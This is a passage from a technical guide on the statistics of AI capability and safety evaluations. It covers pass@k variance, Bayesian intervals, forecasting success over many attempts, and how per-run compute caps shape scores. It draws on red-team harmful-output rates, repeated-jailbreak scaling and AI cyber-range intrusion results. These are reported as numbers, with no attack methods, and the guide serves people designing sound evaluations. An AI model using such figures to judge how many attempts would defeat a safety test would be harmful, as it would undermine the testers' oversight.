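The pass@k estimate varies from one set of runs to the next, even when the formula and counts are correct. It varies most when *n* equals *k*, because each task can then contribute only 0 or 1. This was the case for OpenAI's ExploitBench result for Astra, which took the best of five attempts at each flaw. Extra runs reduce the variation by allowing values between 0 and 1. For a task with a *p* of 0.1, the standard deviation of the pass@5 estimate is 0.49 with five runs, 0.33 with ten and 0.23 with twenty.

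*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives the exact variance (the square of the standard deviation). Take two groups of *k* runs at random from the *n*, and let *r* be the number of runs they share. The more runs they share, the more alike their outcomes, and the less the second group adds. The variance is the sum, over every *r* from 1 to *k*, of the chance of that overlap times its effect:

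C(*k*, *r*) C(*n* − *k*, *k* − *r*) / C(*n*, *k*) × [(1 − *p*)²ᵏ⁻ʳ − (1 − *p*)²ᵏ]

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler approximation of the variance, *k*²(1 − *p*)²ᵏ⁻² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. It works well when *n* is several times *k* but can fail badly when the two are equal. For example, with *n* = *k* = 10 and *p* = 0.3, it gives about an eighth of the true variance.

The approximation shows which tasks cause the noise. Its last part, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, is the variance of the ordinary success rate, and the first part is the factor by which pass@k multiplies that variance. For *k* = 10, the factor is about 40 at a *p* of 0.05 and about 0.16 at a *p* of 0.3. Pass@10 is therefore very uncertain for tasks the model rarely solves and quite stable for tasks it solves fairly often. *MaP* recommends pass@k as a low-variance measure, but it compares pass@k computed from many runs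 with the result of a single run. A tester who has made those runs can also average their results, and for hard tasks that average has a much lower variance than pass@k.

This also affects comparisons between models. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, before and after extra training on business workflows. The trained version had a clearly higher pass@1, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero at *k* = 5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at *k* = 20. The most likely reason is that training made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. However, the benchmark runs each task 20 times, so each task's pass@20 estimate could only be 0 or 1, which would have made a modest difference hard to detect.

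### Noise from runs and noise from tasks

Runs are only one source of chance. The tester also chose these 40 tasks rather than 40 others that would have tested the same skill, and a different set might have been easier or harder. If the tasks are a random sample of the possible ones, the variance of the score is

(variance between tasks + average variance from runs) / number of tasks

The first term measures how much the true values differ from task to task, so more runs per task don't reduce it. The second term shrinks with more runs per task. Adding tasks reduces both.

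The *standard error* of a score is the square root of its variance, and it measures the typical distance between the score and its true value. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for the hypothetical evaluation. The figures for "these 40 tasks" include only the noise from runs, while those for "all such tasks" are calculated as if the 40 were a random sample from a larger population with the same mix of difficulty.

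| Runs per task | Pass@1, these 40 tasks | Pass@1, all such tasks | Pass@10, these 40 tasks | Pass@10, all such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | – | – |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.7 | 0 | 6.6 |

Going from 10 runs per task to 100 costs ten times as much and takes only about one point off the standard error of pass@10 across all tasks of this kind. Adding tasks is a better use of the money. With 800 runs in total, running 40 tasks 20 times each gives a standard error of 7.1 points, while running 80 tasks 10 times each gives 5.5. But a good hacking or biology task can take an expert a long time to write, whereas another run needs only computing power.

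The right column depends on the claim. If the tester wants to know how the model does on these exact tasks, only the noise from runs matters. A capability threshold describes a general ability, so a score used as evidence about it should be reported with the larger uncertainty figure.

To estimate the larger figure, the tester computes the pass@k estimate for each task, takes the standard deviation of those estimates across tasks, and divides by the square root of the number of tasks. The spread between the estimates already includes the noise from runs, so the tester doesn't need to add it separately. The tester can also use the bootstrap, which draws tasks at random from the evaluation, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score, repeating this thousands of times. Each draw must keep all the runs of a task together.

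Pooling the runs as if each were a separate task makes the score look far more certain than it is. With ten runs of each hypothetical task, pooling would give pass@1 a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 5.8. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* demonstrates this mistake on simulated data from 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Both methods gave an average success rate of 48.25%, but the correct standard error was 7.3 points and the pooled one was 2.5. Additional runs kept shrinking the pooled standard error, although the evaluation still contained only 20 tasks.

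Even the correct calculation assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) argues that this assumption rarely holds for agents that operate software. Tasks in the same application share menus and steps, so an agent that can do one is likely to be able to do the others, and 40 tasks may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. Safety testers also choose tasks deliberately, often because they are difficult or because an expert knew of a suitable flaw. No formula can make these tasks a random sample, so the standard error describes only the uncertainty that would remain if they were.

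Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise, which he calls prediction noise (from runs) and data noise (from tasks), on real evaluations with more than 100,000 pairs of models. When he compared two models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger, so averaging several runs per question made small differences much easier to detect. On the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote, two models with accuracy near 50% had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant, with one run per problem and no pairing of results by problem. Pairing the results and averaging several runs reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

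This finding differs from the table, where extra runs soon stop helping, because it concerns the difference between two models' scores. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the data noise. Comparing a single score with a fixed cut-off doesn't cancel that noise. In the hypothetical evaluation, the variance between tasks is 0.128 for pass@1 and the average variance of a single run is 0.087, so the tasks contribute more noise than the runs even before any averaging. Some noise may cancel when the cut-off comes from human experts who answered the same questions, as with OpenAI's laboratory test, because an easy set of questions would raise the experts' scores too.

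Wang also warns against the common shortcut of running the whole evaluation a few times and reporting the spread of the final scores. That spread omits data noise, and he criticises the error bars of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for this omission. The spread of a few final scores is also a poor estimate of prediction noise. In his example with 100 questions and five runs, estimating prediction noise from the individual questions instead reduced the variance of the estimate about 500-fold.

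A tester who wants to know how much of the scatter comes from each source needs one more correction. Tasks' observed success rates differ partly because of luck, so their variance overstates the true differences between tasks. For pass@1, the tester can correct this by subtracting the average of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1) from the variance of the rates, where *p̂* is a task's observed success rate. With few runs per task, the correction matters no matter how many tasks there are. When Wang compared two models using five runs per question, omitting it put the estimate of data noise about 70% off even with 2,000 questions.

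### Small samples and Bayesian intervals

Testers commonly calculate a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. This relies on the estimate following a bell curve, which is approximately true only with plenty of data. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) reports that such intervals often understate the uncertainty in small evaluations, and may extend below 0% or above 100% or have zero width.

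The bell-curve interval works poorly for Irregular's network attack, whose success rate may rest on one success in 24 runs. With those counts, the interval runs from about −4% to 12%, although a success rate can't be negative. If the model had failed all 24 times, the estimated standard error would have been zero and the interval would have been a single point at 0%, even though 24 failures don't prove the attack is impossible.

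A Bayesian calculation avoids both problems. The tester starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what *p* might be before any runs, and updates it with the results to get a *posterior*. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the posterior after *c* successes in *n* runs is a beta distribution with parameters *c* + 1 and *n* − *c* + 1, which covers only values between 0 and 1. The middle 95% of the posterior is a 95% *credible interval*.

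For one success in 24 runs, the credible interval for the success rate is 1.0% to 20.4%. At $40.18 per run, the expected cost of a success could be from about $200 to $4,100, compared with the $965 that Irregular reported. For three successes in ten runs, the interval for *p* is 0.11 to 0.61, and the interval for pass@5 is 0.44 to 0.99. On a single task, the pass@5 interval is several times wider than the gap between the two pass@5 estimates of 0.832 and 0.917.

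Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with the posterior estimate of a model's average success probability, because they found that model rankings were unstable. According to the project page for *Don't Pass@k*, they ranked 11 models after eight runs per question, and the order changed when they added a ninth. It changed again at 16 runs, and on one mathematics competition it had not fully settled after 80. They then measured how many runs each method needed before its ranking matched the one from all 80 runs and stayed there. On questions from one competition, HMMT, the Bayesian estimate needed about 44 runs on average and pass@k needed about 70. On another, BrUMO, the Bayesian estimate needed 27 and pass@k needed 49. On two other question sets, pass@k often failed to match the 80-run ranking at all.

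The comparison favours their method, though, because the reference ranking was based on average success after 80 runs, and pass@k measures something different. A model that solves a few extra problems, but only very rarely, can have a higher true pass@8 and a lower average than another model, so the two rankings can differ even without sampling noise. With a uniform prior, their method also ranks models in the same order as the plain average, so the experiment shows that rankings by average success stabilise in fewer runs than rankings by pass@k. That is a good reason to use the average for a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a tester who needs to know what an attacker could achieve in eight attempts.

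The Bayesian approach can estimate pass@k too. Scorio, the software that Hariri and colleagues released, computes the posterior average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ for each task and then averages over tasks. The result depends heavily on the prior. The next table gives the average score that each method would produce over many repetitions of the hypothetical evaluation, with ten runs per task. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight than the uniform prior on values of *p* close to 0 and 1. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses this prior to sort training tasks by difficulty, because it avoids treating a task with no successes as certainly impossible.

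| Method | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 51.5% | 59.3% |
| Standard estimator | 51.5% | 59.3% |
| Plug-in estimator | 48.7% | 54.5% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 62.7% | 74.4% |

The uniform prior overstates pass@10 by 15 points. Most of the excess comes from tasks on which all ten runs failed. The standard estimator gives such a task a pass@10 of 0, while the uniform prior gives it 0.48 and the Jeffreys prior 0.29. The uniform prior raises pass@1 only from 31.3% to 34.4%, but its effect is large when *k* is as big as *n*, because even a small chance of success on each attempt adds up over ten attempts.

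When the aim is to rule out a capability, an estimate that errs high is cautious, but here the prior happens to produce that caution and nobody chose the margin. A better prior would reflect how often tasks of this kind turn out to be impossible. One could estimate it from all the tasks in the evaluation together or, as Hariri and colleagues suggest, use results from an earlier version of the model. Using earlier results is risky in safety testing because a weaker predecessor would pull down the new model's score when the test is meant to determine whether the new model has become dangerous.

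These intervals also don't account for the choice of tasks. The formulas in *Don't Pass@k* and Scorio include only the uncertainty about each question in the set, so they correspond to the "these 40 tasks" columns above. Scorio also uses a normal approximation for the final interval and truncates it at 0 and 1. A tester who wants to generalise beyond these tasks has to add the variance between tasks, whether the rest of the calculation is Bayesian or frequentist. How a developer should act on an interval that contains the threshold is discussed later.

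On average, ten runs of each hypothetical task leave about 16 tasks with no successes. The model cannot solve ten of these, but it could solve the other six, nearly all of which have a *p* of 0.05. Because all 16 have zero successes, the tester can separate the two groups only with more runs or an assumption about how success probabilities vary. The standard estimator doesn't require separating them as long as *k* is no larger than *n*. When *k* is larger than *n*, there are no sets of *k* runs to count, so the tester has to assume something about those 16 tasks.

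## Estimating success over more attempts than were run

Testers may have the budget for only ten runs per task when an attacker could make a thousand attempts. The standard estimator can't estimate success over more attempts than were run, so testers can either calculate how high the model's success rate could still be given the failures so far, or assume a pattern in how difficulty varies across tasks and use it to extrapolate. The result depends mostly on the tasks where every run failed.

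### When every run fails

If a task has a per-run success probability of *p*, all *n* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability drops to 5%. If *p* were any higher, an unbroken series of failures would have been less than a one-in-twenty event. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten failed runs, the bound is 25.9%, so a model that fails ten times out of ten could still succeed about once in four attempts. For larger *n*, the bound is about 3/*n* (the rule of three), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the model had failed all 24 runs of Irregular's network attack, the bound would have been 11.7%, and at $40.18 per run, a success might have cost as little as $340.

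*R-BED* (2026), a framework for weighing evidence about AI systems, gives the general formula for the upper bound on *p* after *n* attempts that all fail, 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*), where *c* is the confidence level. At 99% confidence, the bound after ten failures is 36.9%. The next table gives these bounds at 95% confidence.

| Failed runs, with no successes | Per-run success probability | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
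|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 64.4% | 100.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When all *n* runs of a task fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on pass@n is 95%, however large *n* is, because it is calculated from the per-run success rate that gives *n* runs a 5% chance of all failing. After 1,000 failed runs, a tester still cannot rule out a 95% chance that another 1,000 would include a success. Getting the bound on pass@k below 50% takes about 4.3 failed runs for every attempt the attacker could make, and getting it below 5% takes about 58. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is 5,800 runs of a single task, or roughly $235,000 at the network attack's price per run.

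The bound is tighter for an average over many tasks. Suppose a model failed all ten runs on each of the 40 tasks. The worst case that fits these 400 failures at 95% confidence is a *p* of 0.75% on every task, which gives an average pass@10 of 7.2%. But the same *p* gives a pass@100 of 52.7%, so the model could still be above the 50% threshold for an attacker with 100 attempts per task.

Tests of whether a model will produce harmful output follow the same arithmetic, with prompts in place of runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given true rate of harmful answers would give none during a test. The three test sizes below are those of AdvBench (a widely used set of harmful requests), the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed, and a size that Kaur takes as the practical limit.

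| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

To keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%, a test needs 299 prompts for a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to exclude a rate of 1 in 100, but none can exclude the two lower rates. Kaur argues that such tests are still useful, since a clean result on AdvBench establishes a rate below 1 in 174. Showing that a model is safer than some alternative takes more prompts. A clean result needs 458 prompts to favour a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by ten to one. For rates below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts wouldn't favour a rate half as high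 by two to one, and Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence there.

All these figures assume independent trials. Test designers often write prompts in families from a common template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family tends to refuse the others. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by 1.9 to get the effective number, so 299 clean prompts exclude only rates above about 1.9%. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has made one trial. Separate runs of an agent from a fresh start avoid this problem, but hacking and biology evaluations typically include only a handful of runs per task, so they fall in the top rows of the first table.

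### Why the average rises slowly

A bound describes the worst case. To get a best estimate for larger *k*, a tester has to know how pass@k grows.

On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt. The average failure rate over many tasks shrinks more and more slowly, because the easy tasks soon get close to 100% success and have little left to gain. In the hypothetical evaluation, pass@k rises by 15.6 points between 10 attempts and 100, and the ten tasks with a *p* of 0.05 account for 14.8 of them. As a rough guide, a task affects the curve when *k* is near 1/*p*, because the model almost never solves it in far fewer attempts and almost always does in far more. Pass@1,000 therefore depends on how many tasks have a *p* near 0.001, and ten attempts at such a task will all fail 99% of the time.

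Suppose the tasks' success probabilities, *p*, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all *k* attempts fail is then 1/(*k* + 1), which falls from 9.1% at ten attempts to 1.0% at a hundred. If every task had a *p* of 0.5 instead, the chance would be 0.1% at ten attempts. More generally, if the share of tasks with a *p* below some small value *x* is proportional to *x* raised to a power *a*, the average failure rate at large *k* is proportional to *k*⁻ᵃ. This power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With an *a* of 0.25, ten times as many attempts remove only 44% of the remaining failures.

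Researchers found the regularity before they had this explanation. In 2024, *Large Language Monkeys* fitted power laws to success on mathematics and programming problems over thousands of samples, and Hughes and colleagues reported a similar pattern for repeated jailbreak attempts. These results suggested that measuring pass@k at small *k* and extrapolating the fitted curve would be enough to forecast it at larger *k*.

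### From a straight line to a distribution of difficulty

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested that approach and found that it often predicted success rates above 100%. In the hypothetical evaluation, for example, a straight line through the true pass@1 and pass@10 on logarithmic axes reaches 113% at 100 attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues identify four faults in the regression:

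- The estimates of pass@k at different *k* come from the same runs, so they are not the independent data points that ordinary regression assumes. On a single task with some successes and some failures, any one of them determines all the others.
- The estimates are not equally noisy, yet the regression gives them equal weight.
- Some sets of problems don't follow a power law at all.
- Where a power law does hold, it may hold only at large *k*. If the average failure rate were 0.9/*k* + 0.05/*k*^0.2, the first term would make up 74% of it at ten attempts and 7% at a thousand. A line fitted to small *k* would follow the wrong term.

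Their alternative is to estimate the distribution of success probabilities and calculate pass@k from it. They assume that *p* varies across tasks according to a beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*. Under this assumption, the chance of seeing *c* successes in *n* runs of a randomly chosen task is

C(*n*, *c*) × B(*c* + *α*, *n* − *c* + *β*) / B(*α*, *β*)

where B is the beta function, a standard function that most statistical software includes. This is the *beta-binomial* distribution. A computer searches for the *α* and *β* that make the observed counts on all the tasks together as likely as possible, and the forecast is

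pass@k = 1 − B(*α*, *β* + *k*) / B(*α*, *β*)

The method treats a task with no successes as evidence that low values of *p* are common, so there is no need to decide whether the task is impossible. It also avoids the large overestimate that a uniform prior produced, because it fits the prior to the tasks. A beta distribution fitted to the average counts from ten runs of each hypothetical task gives a pass@10 of 58.9%, compared with a true value of 59.3%.

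Kazdan and colleagues also changed how they allocated runs, giving each new run to the task with the fewest successes so far and, among ties, to the one with the fewest attempts. If a tester knew every *p*, they would minimise the variance of a simple plug-in estimate by giving each task runs in proportion to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)²ᵏ⁻¹. For pass@10 in the hypothetical evaluation, that would put 88% of the runs on the tasks with a *p* of 0.05, nearly all the rest on those with a *p* of 0.3, and none on the impossible ones.

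In practice the tester can't tell which tasks are impossible. With 400 runs in total, a tester following the rule of Kazdan and colleagues would use about 220 on the ten impossible tasks, or 22 each. Those runs are still informative, since 22 failures are stronger evidence than ten. The rule also reduces the number of tasks without a success from about 16 to 13. Because the number of runs per task depends on the results, averaging the tasks' observed success rates would give a biased score. The beta-binomial calculation remains valid whatever rule the tester used to choose the next task, because it uses the successes and attempts on each task.

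To test the method, Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from programming contests, a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, and AdvBench. They fitted each method to a small part of the records, then compared its forecasts of success rates over up to 1,000 attempts with the rates in the full set. In the main comparison, the budget was 10,000 samples for a whole problem set, or fewer than 100 per problem. The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across the models and problem sets. For some models, their average squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so their typical error was less than a third as large.

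They give exact error figures for a simulation with 64 problems, success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only 256 runs in total. The earlier competing method sorts observed success rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution. The table converts the two methods' average squared errors in pass@1,000 into typical errors in percentage points.

| Method | Equal runs per problem | More runs on hard problems |
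|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Binned beta | 17.4 | 5.1 |

The simulation is an easy case for the beta-binomial method. An even spread between 0 and 1 is a beta distribution, so the method's central assumption was exactly right, and the true pass@1,000 was 99.9%. The results on real problems are better evidence, but they come from mathematics, programming and jailbreaking with older models, where each attempt costs little to run. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that *p* stays fixed across attempts, which excludes attackers who learn from their failures.

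### Tasks that no number of attempts will solve

A beta distribution puts no probability on a *p* of exactly zero. However many tasks look hopeless, the fitted curve treats each of them as merely very hard, so the forecast approaches 100% as *k* grows. The hypothetical model can never score above 75%. Fitting a beta distribution to its average counts from ten runs per task gives an *α* of about 0.24 and a *β* of about 0.51, with these forecasts:

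| Attempts per task | True score | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.3% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 74.9% | 76.0% |
| 1,000 | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| 10,000 | 75.0% | 91.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 75.0% | 97.2% |

The forecast is very accurate at 100 attempts, ten times as many as the tester ran, but 11 percentage points too high at 1,000. A tester who checked it at 100 would have no warning of the error at 1,000. That error would cause a false alarm if the threshold were 80%, but would make no difference if it were 50%.

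An obvious fix is to add a parameter for the share of tasks with a *p* of exactly zero, which statisticians call *zero inflation*. Kazdan and colleagues tried a version of this. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, ICML machine-learning conference, 2026) compared several distributions of this general kind on three sets of programming problems. Explicit zero inflation was particularly informative in a setting where many tasks had success probabilities at or near zero.

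Allowing for a share of impossible tasks doesn't help in the hypothetical evaluation with ten runs per task. The fitted beta distribution already implies slightly more tasks without a success (41.1%) than the true average (40.7%), so the best-fitting share of impossible tasks is zero and the forecast stays the same. Even with 100 runs per task, the best-fitting share is only about 14%, while the true share is 25%. With too few runs, the tester can't use the success counts to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones.

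A *hierarchical Bayesian* model can at least report this uncertainty. The method of Kazdan and colleagues uses single estimates of *α* and *β*. A fully Bayesian version gives these parameters a probability distribution too, so the interval around pass@k reflects uncertainty about how difficulty varies as well as about each task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such a model for the pass@k of a whole set of tasks. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, describes a general framework for models of this type, published by the UK's AI Security Institute. The interval still depends on the family of distributions the tester chose. If a hierarchical model uses a beta distribution without zero inflation, its estimate of pass@k will also approach 100% as k grows, however wide the error bars are.

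### What a fixed number of runs cannot determine

Adding more tasks doesn't generally make up for having too few attempts per task. If a tester runs each task once and the model solves half of them, every task might have a *p* of 0.5, or half might be certain successes and the rest impossible. Pass@2 is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second. Running a million tasks once each would give the same result in both cases, and the tester can distinguish them only by running each task a second time.

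Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that for any number *n* of runs per task, the distribution of success counts determines the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*ⁿ, which are enough to calculate pass@k for any *k* up to *n*. For larger *k*, many distributions of task difficulty usually produce the same counts but different scores, so even unlimited tasks would only narrow pass@k to a range.

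They calculated this range for Llama 3 models, using the same kind of 10,000-attempt records. They treated the distribution of counts as known exactly, so the ranges leave out the noise from having few tasks. Converted from failure rates into pass@1,000, their results are:

| Problem set and model | From all 10,000 runs | Range allowed by 16 runs | Range allowed by 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests, 70B | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |
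| MATH, 8B | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
| MATH, 70B | 96.9% | 92.5–100.0% | 96.8–96.9% |
| School mathematics, 70B | 99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |

Sixteen runs per problem leave the programming score uncertain by 27 points, while 64 runs nearly determine every score in the table. Singh and Singh warn that this improvement depends on the details of the problem set and don't claim that 64 runs are enough in general. Fewer runs can be enough when an evaluation has only a few distinct levels of difficulty. For example, with unlimited tasks like the 40 hypothetical ones, ten runs each would determine the 75% ceiling.

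Real evaluations have a limited number of tasks, which adds a lot of uncertainty. Singh and Singh give a cautious interval that assumes nothing about how difficulty is distributed. The tester finds the exact 95% interval, from *a* to *b*, for the share of tasks with no successes in *n* runs. The average failure rate after *k* attempts then lies between *a*^(*k*/*n*) and *b*. It can't exceed *b*, because more attempts never increase the failure rate, and it reaches the lower limit if all the tasks are equally hard. When 16 of 40 tasks have no successes in ten runs, *a* is 24.9% and *b* is 56.7%, so pass@100 could be anywhere from 43% to practically 100%. The beta-binomial forecast of 76.0% is much more precise, but only because it assumes a shape for the difficulty distribution.

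Singh and Singh also tested that assumption. With 64 runs per problem, the beta-binomial forecast of pass@1,000 for the programming contests was 27.7%, compared with 31.9% for their best estimate, which allowed for some chance of success on unsolved problems. On the two MATH sets, the forecast was one or two points too low. On school mathematics, it understated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 85 because its smooth curve missed one very hard problem among many easy ones, but this changed the score by only a fifth of a percentage point. The four-point error on programming matters more for a cut-off on dangerous capability, and it is in the unsafe direction because it makes the model look less capable.

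Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, made a similar check on a small mathematics model and five further-trained versions of it. Yang ran each model 256 times on 3,000 problems and estimated the distribution of difficulty without assuming a beta shape. Yang then recorded forecasts of how far each trained version would be ahead of or behind the original after 4,096 attempts, before measuring the actual gaps. The forecasts were off by 0.1 to 1.5 points. All the measured gaps were smaller than one point, and two of the five forecasts had the wrong sign. All five measurements fell inside the forecasts' 90% intervals, which were six or seven points wide. Forecasts this accurate could help compare a score with a distant cut-off, but not decide which of two similar models is better.

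Success probabilities well below 1/*n* cause much of this difficulty. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, there is a 77% chance that all 256 runs fail, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 99.7%. A tester who sees 256 failures therefore has little reason to prefer one value to the other. But over 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% if *p* is 1 in 1,000 and 4% if it is 1 in 100,000.

Yang reduced the number of runs needed for the direct measurement by making 4,096 fresh runs only on each of the 700 problems that at least one model had solved eight times or fewer in 256. The models were almost certain to solve the other 2,300 within 4,096 attempts. In the hypothetical evaluation, a tester could run every task ten times and then make 100 fresh runs of each task with two successes or fewer. That would measure pass@100 with about 2,800 runs instead of 4,000, without assuming a distribution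 of difficulty. The reduction is modest because many of the tasks are hard, as they tend to be in tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Estimating a rare success from its parts

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to avoid the need for so many runs by dividing long tasks into *milestones*, such as downloading a program, creating a cryptocurrency wallet with it and generating an address. They estimated the chance of passing each milestone from a starting point where the earlier ones were already complete, then multiplied these estimates.

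Testing milestones separately can make good use of a small budget. If a task has two milestones and the model passes each 5% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 400 runs on average. A hundred full runs have a 78% chance of producing no successes, and only about five will reach the second milestone. Splitting the same effort equally between the two milestones reduces the variance of the estimate to about a tenth.

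Other researchers tested the method on ten short agent tasks, with 100 runs of each task and each milestone. When they counted a full run as successful only if the model completed every milestone in order, the estimates matched the measured success rates on nine of the ten tasks. When they checked only the final answer, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on seven. The estimates were usually too low, and on one task the method gave 39% when the model reached the right answer 79% of the time. Models skipped steps, took them in a different order or found another route, and multiplying milestone probabilities leaves these successes out. Safety testers need to count them because an attacker wouldn't care which route the model took.

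For milestones that the model never passed, Phuong and colleagues used *expert best-of-N*. At each step the model proposes *N* possible actions, the software ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them, and a human expert picks the highest-ranked one that would make progress. Picking the action ranked *i* multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), so picking a lower-ranked action reduces the estimate more.

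The factor is one half even when the expert picks the model's top choice. Eight trivial steps therefore reduce the estimate to 1 in 256, or 0.4%, although the model needed no help. In the same test on ten tasks, the estimate for a simple exercise in repeatedly doubling a number was 0.4%, but the model completed it in 96% of full runs. Overall, the estimates had almost no relation to the measured success rates. The testers proposed finding the share of sampled actions that would make progress at each step and multiplying those shares. This tracked the measured rates better, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a poor action, and on one task it gave 24% when the measured rate was 58%. The testers concluded that only complete runs were reliable enough for important decisions.

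## Setting the compute budget for each run

The tester sets a compute limit for each run. A run that reaches this limit without solving the task counts as a failure, so the limit helps determine each task's per-run success probability.

Suppose the hypothetical evaluation capped each run at 2.5 million tokens, and that raising the cap to 50 million would change the four success probabilities from 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and 0 to 0.95, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.05. Pass@1 would rise from 31.3% to 52.5% and cross the threshold. The 75% ceiling on pass@k would also disappear, because the ten tasks that looked impossible only needed longer runs. Adding more runs at 2.5 million tokens could not have revealed this, because the model would have failed those tasks every time.

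### How a limit becomes a failure

Testers can limit the tokens, turns, elapsed time, or money used in each run. A turn is one response from the model, usually followed by the output of the command it gave. Many setups combine several limits, and a run ends at whichever it reaches first.

A token limit that counts input as well as output is reached sooner than the transcript's length suggests, because the software normally resends the whole history of the run to the model at each turn. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per turn will have used 2.5 million tokens after about 70 turns, although its transcript is only 70,000 tokens long.

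A common cap on tokens would have greatly changed the result of a recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At least half of the runs therefore used more than 50 million tokens, so a cap at that level, which AISI has used for other hacking tasks, would have cut the model's success rate from 100% to 50% or less. A 24-hour time limit would have had a similar effect on GPT-6 Astra, whose median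 run took 42.6 hours.

The same thing happens on a much smaller scale. In one experiment in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent with 115,000 output tokens for each construction task succeeded in only 1 of 48 runs, because it used up the budget before writing anything. With twice the budget, it succeeded in 32 of 62. In four further runs, the agent had the larger budget but its instructions still listed the smaller one. All four succeeded, so the limit enforced by the software mattered rather than the one in the instructions.

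A run that stops at the cap might have failed anyway. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a budget of 5 million tokens, and 21 runs ended when it ran out. When the experimenters repeated those runs without the forced stop, some agents did substantially better, but many weak results had other causes. The instructions also stated the budget, so an agent that overran it had managed its work badly. Whether that should count against the model depends on the threat, since an attacker who can buy more tokens doesn't need a model that budgets well.

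*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines a measured success rate as a property of the model together with its tasks, tools, software and budget. A statement such as "The model scores 31%" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies those conditions.

### Building a success curve from run logs

Testers don't need a separate experiment for each possible budget. If the software logs the running token count, one set of long runs gives the score at every smaller cap. For each run, the tester records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at a budget of *t* tokens is then

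*S*(*t*) = (runs that had succeeded by token *t*) / (all runs)

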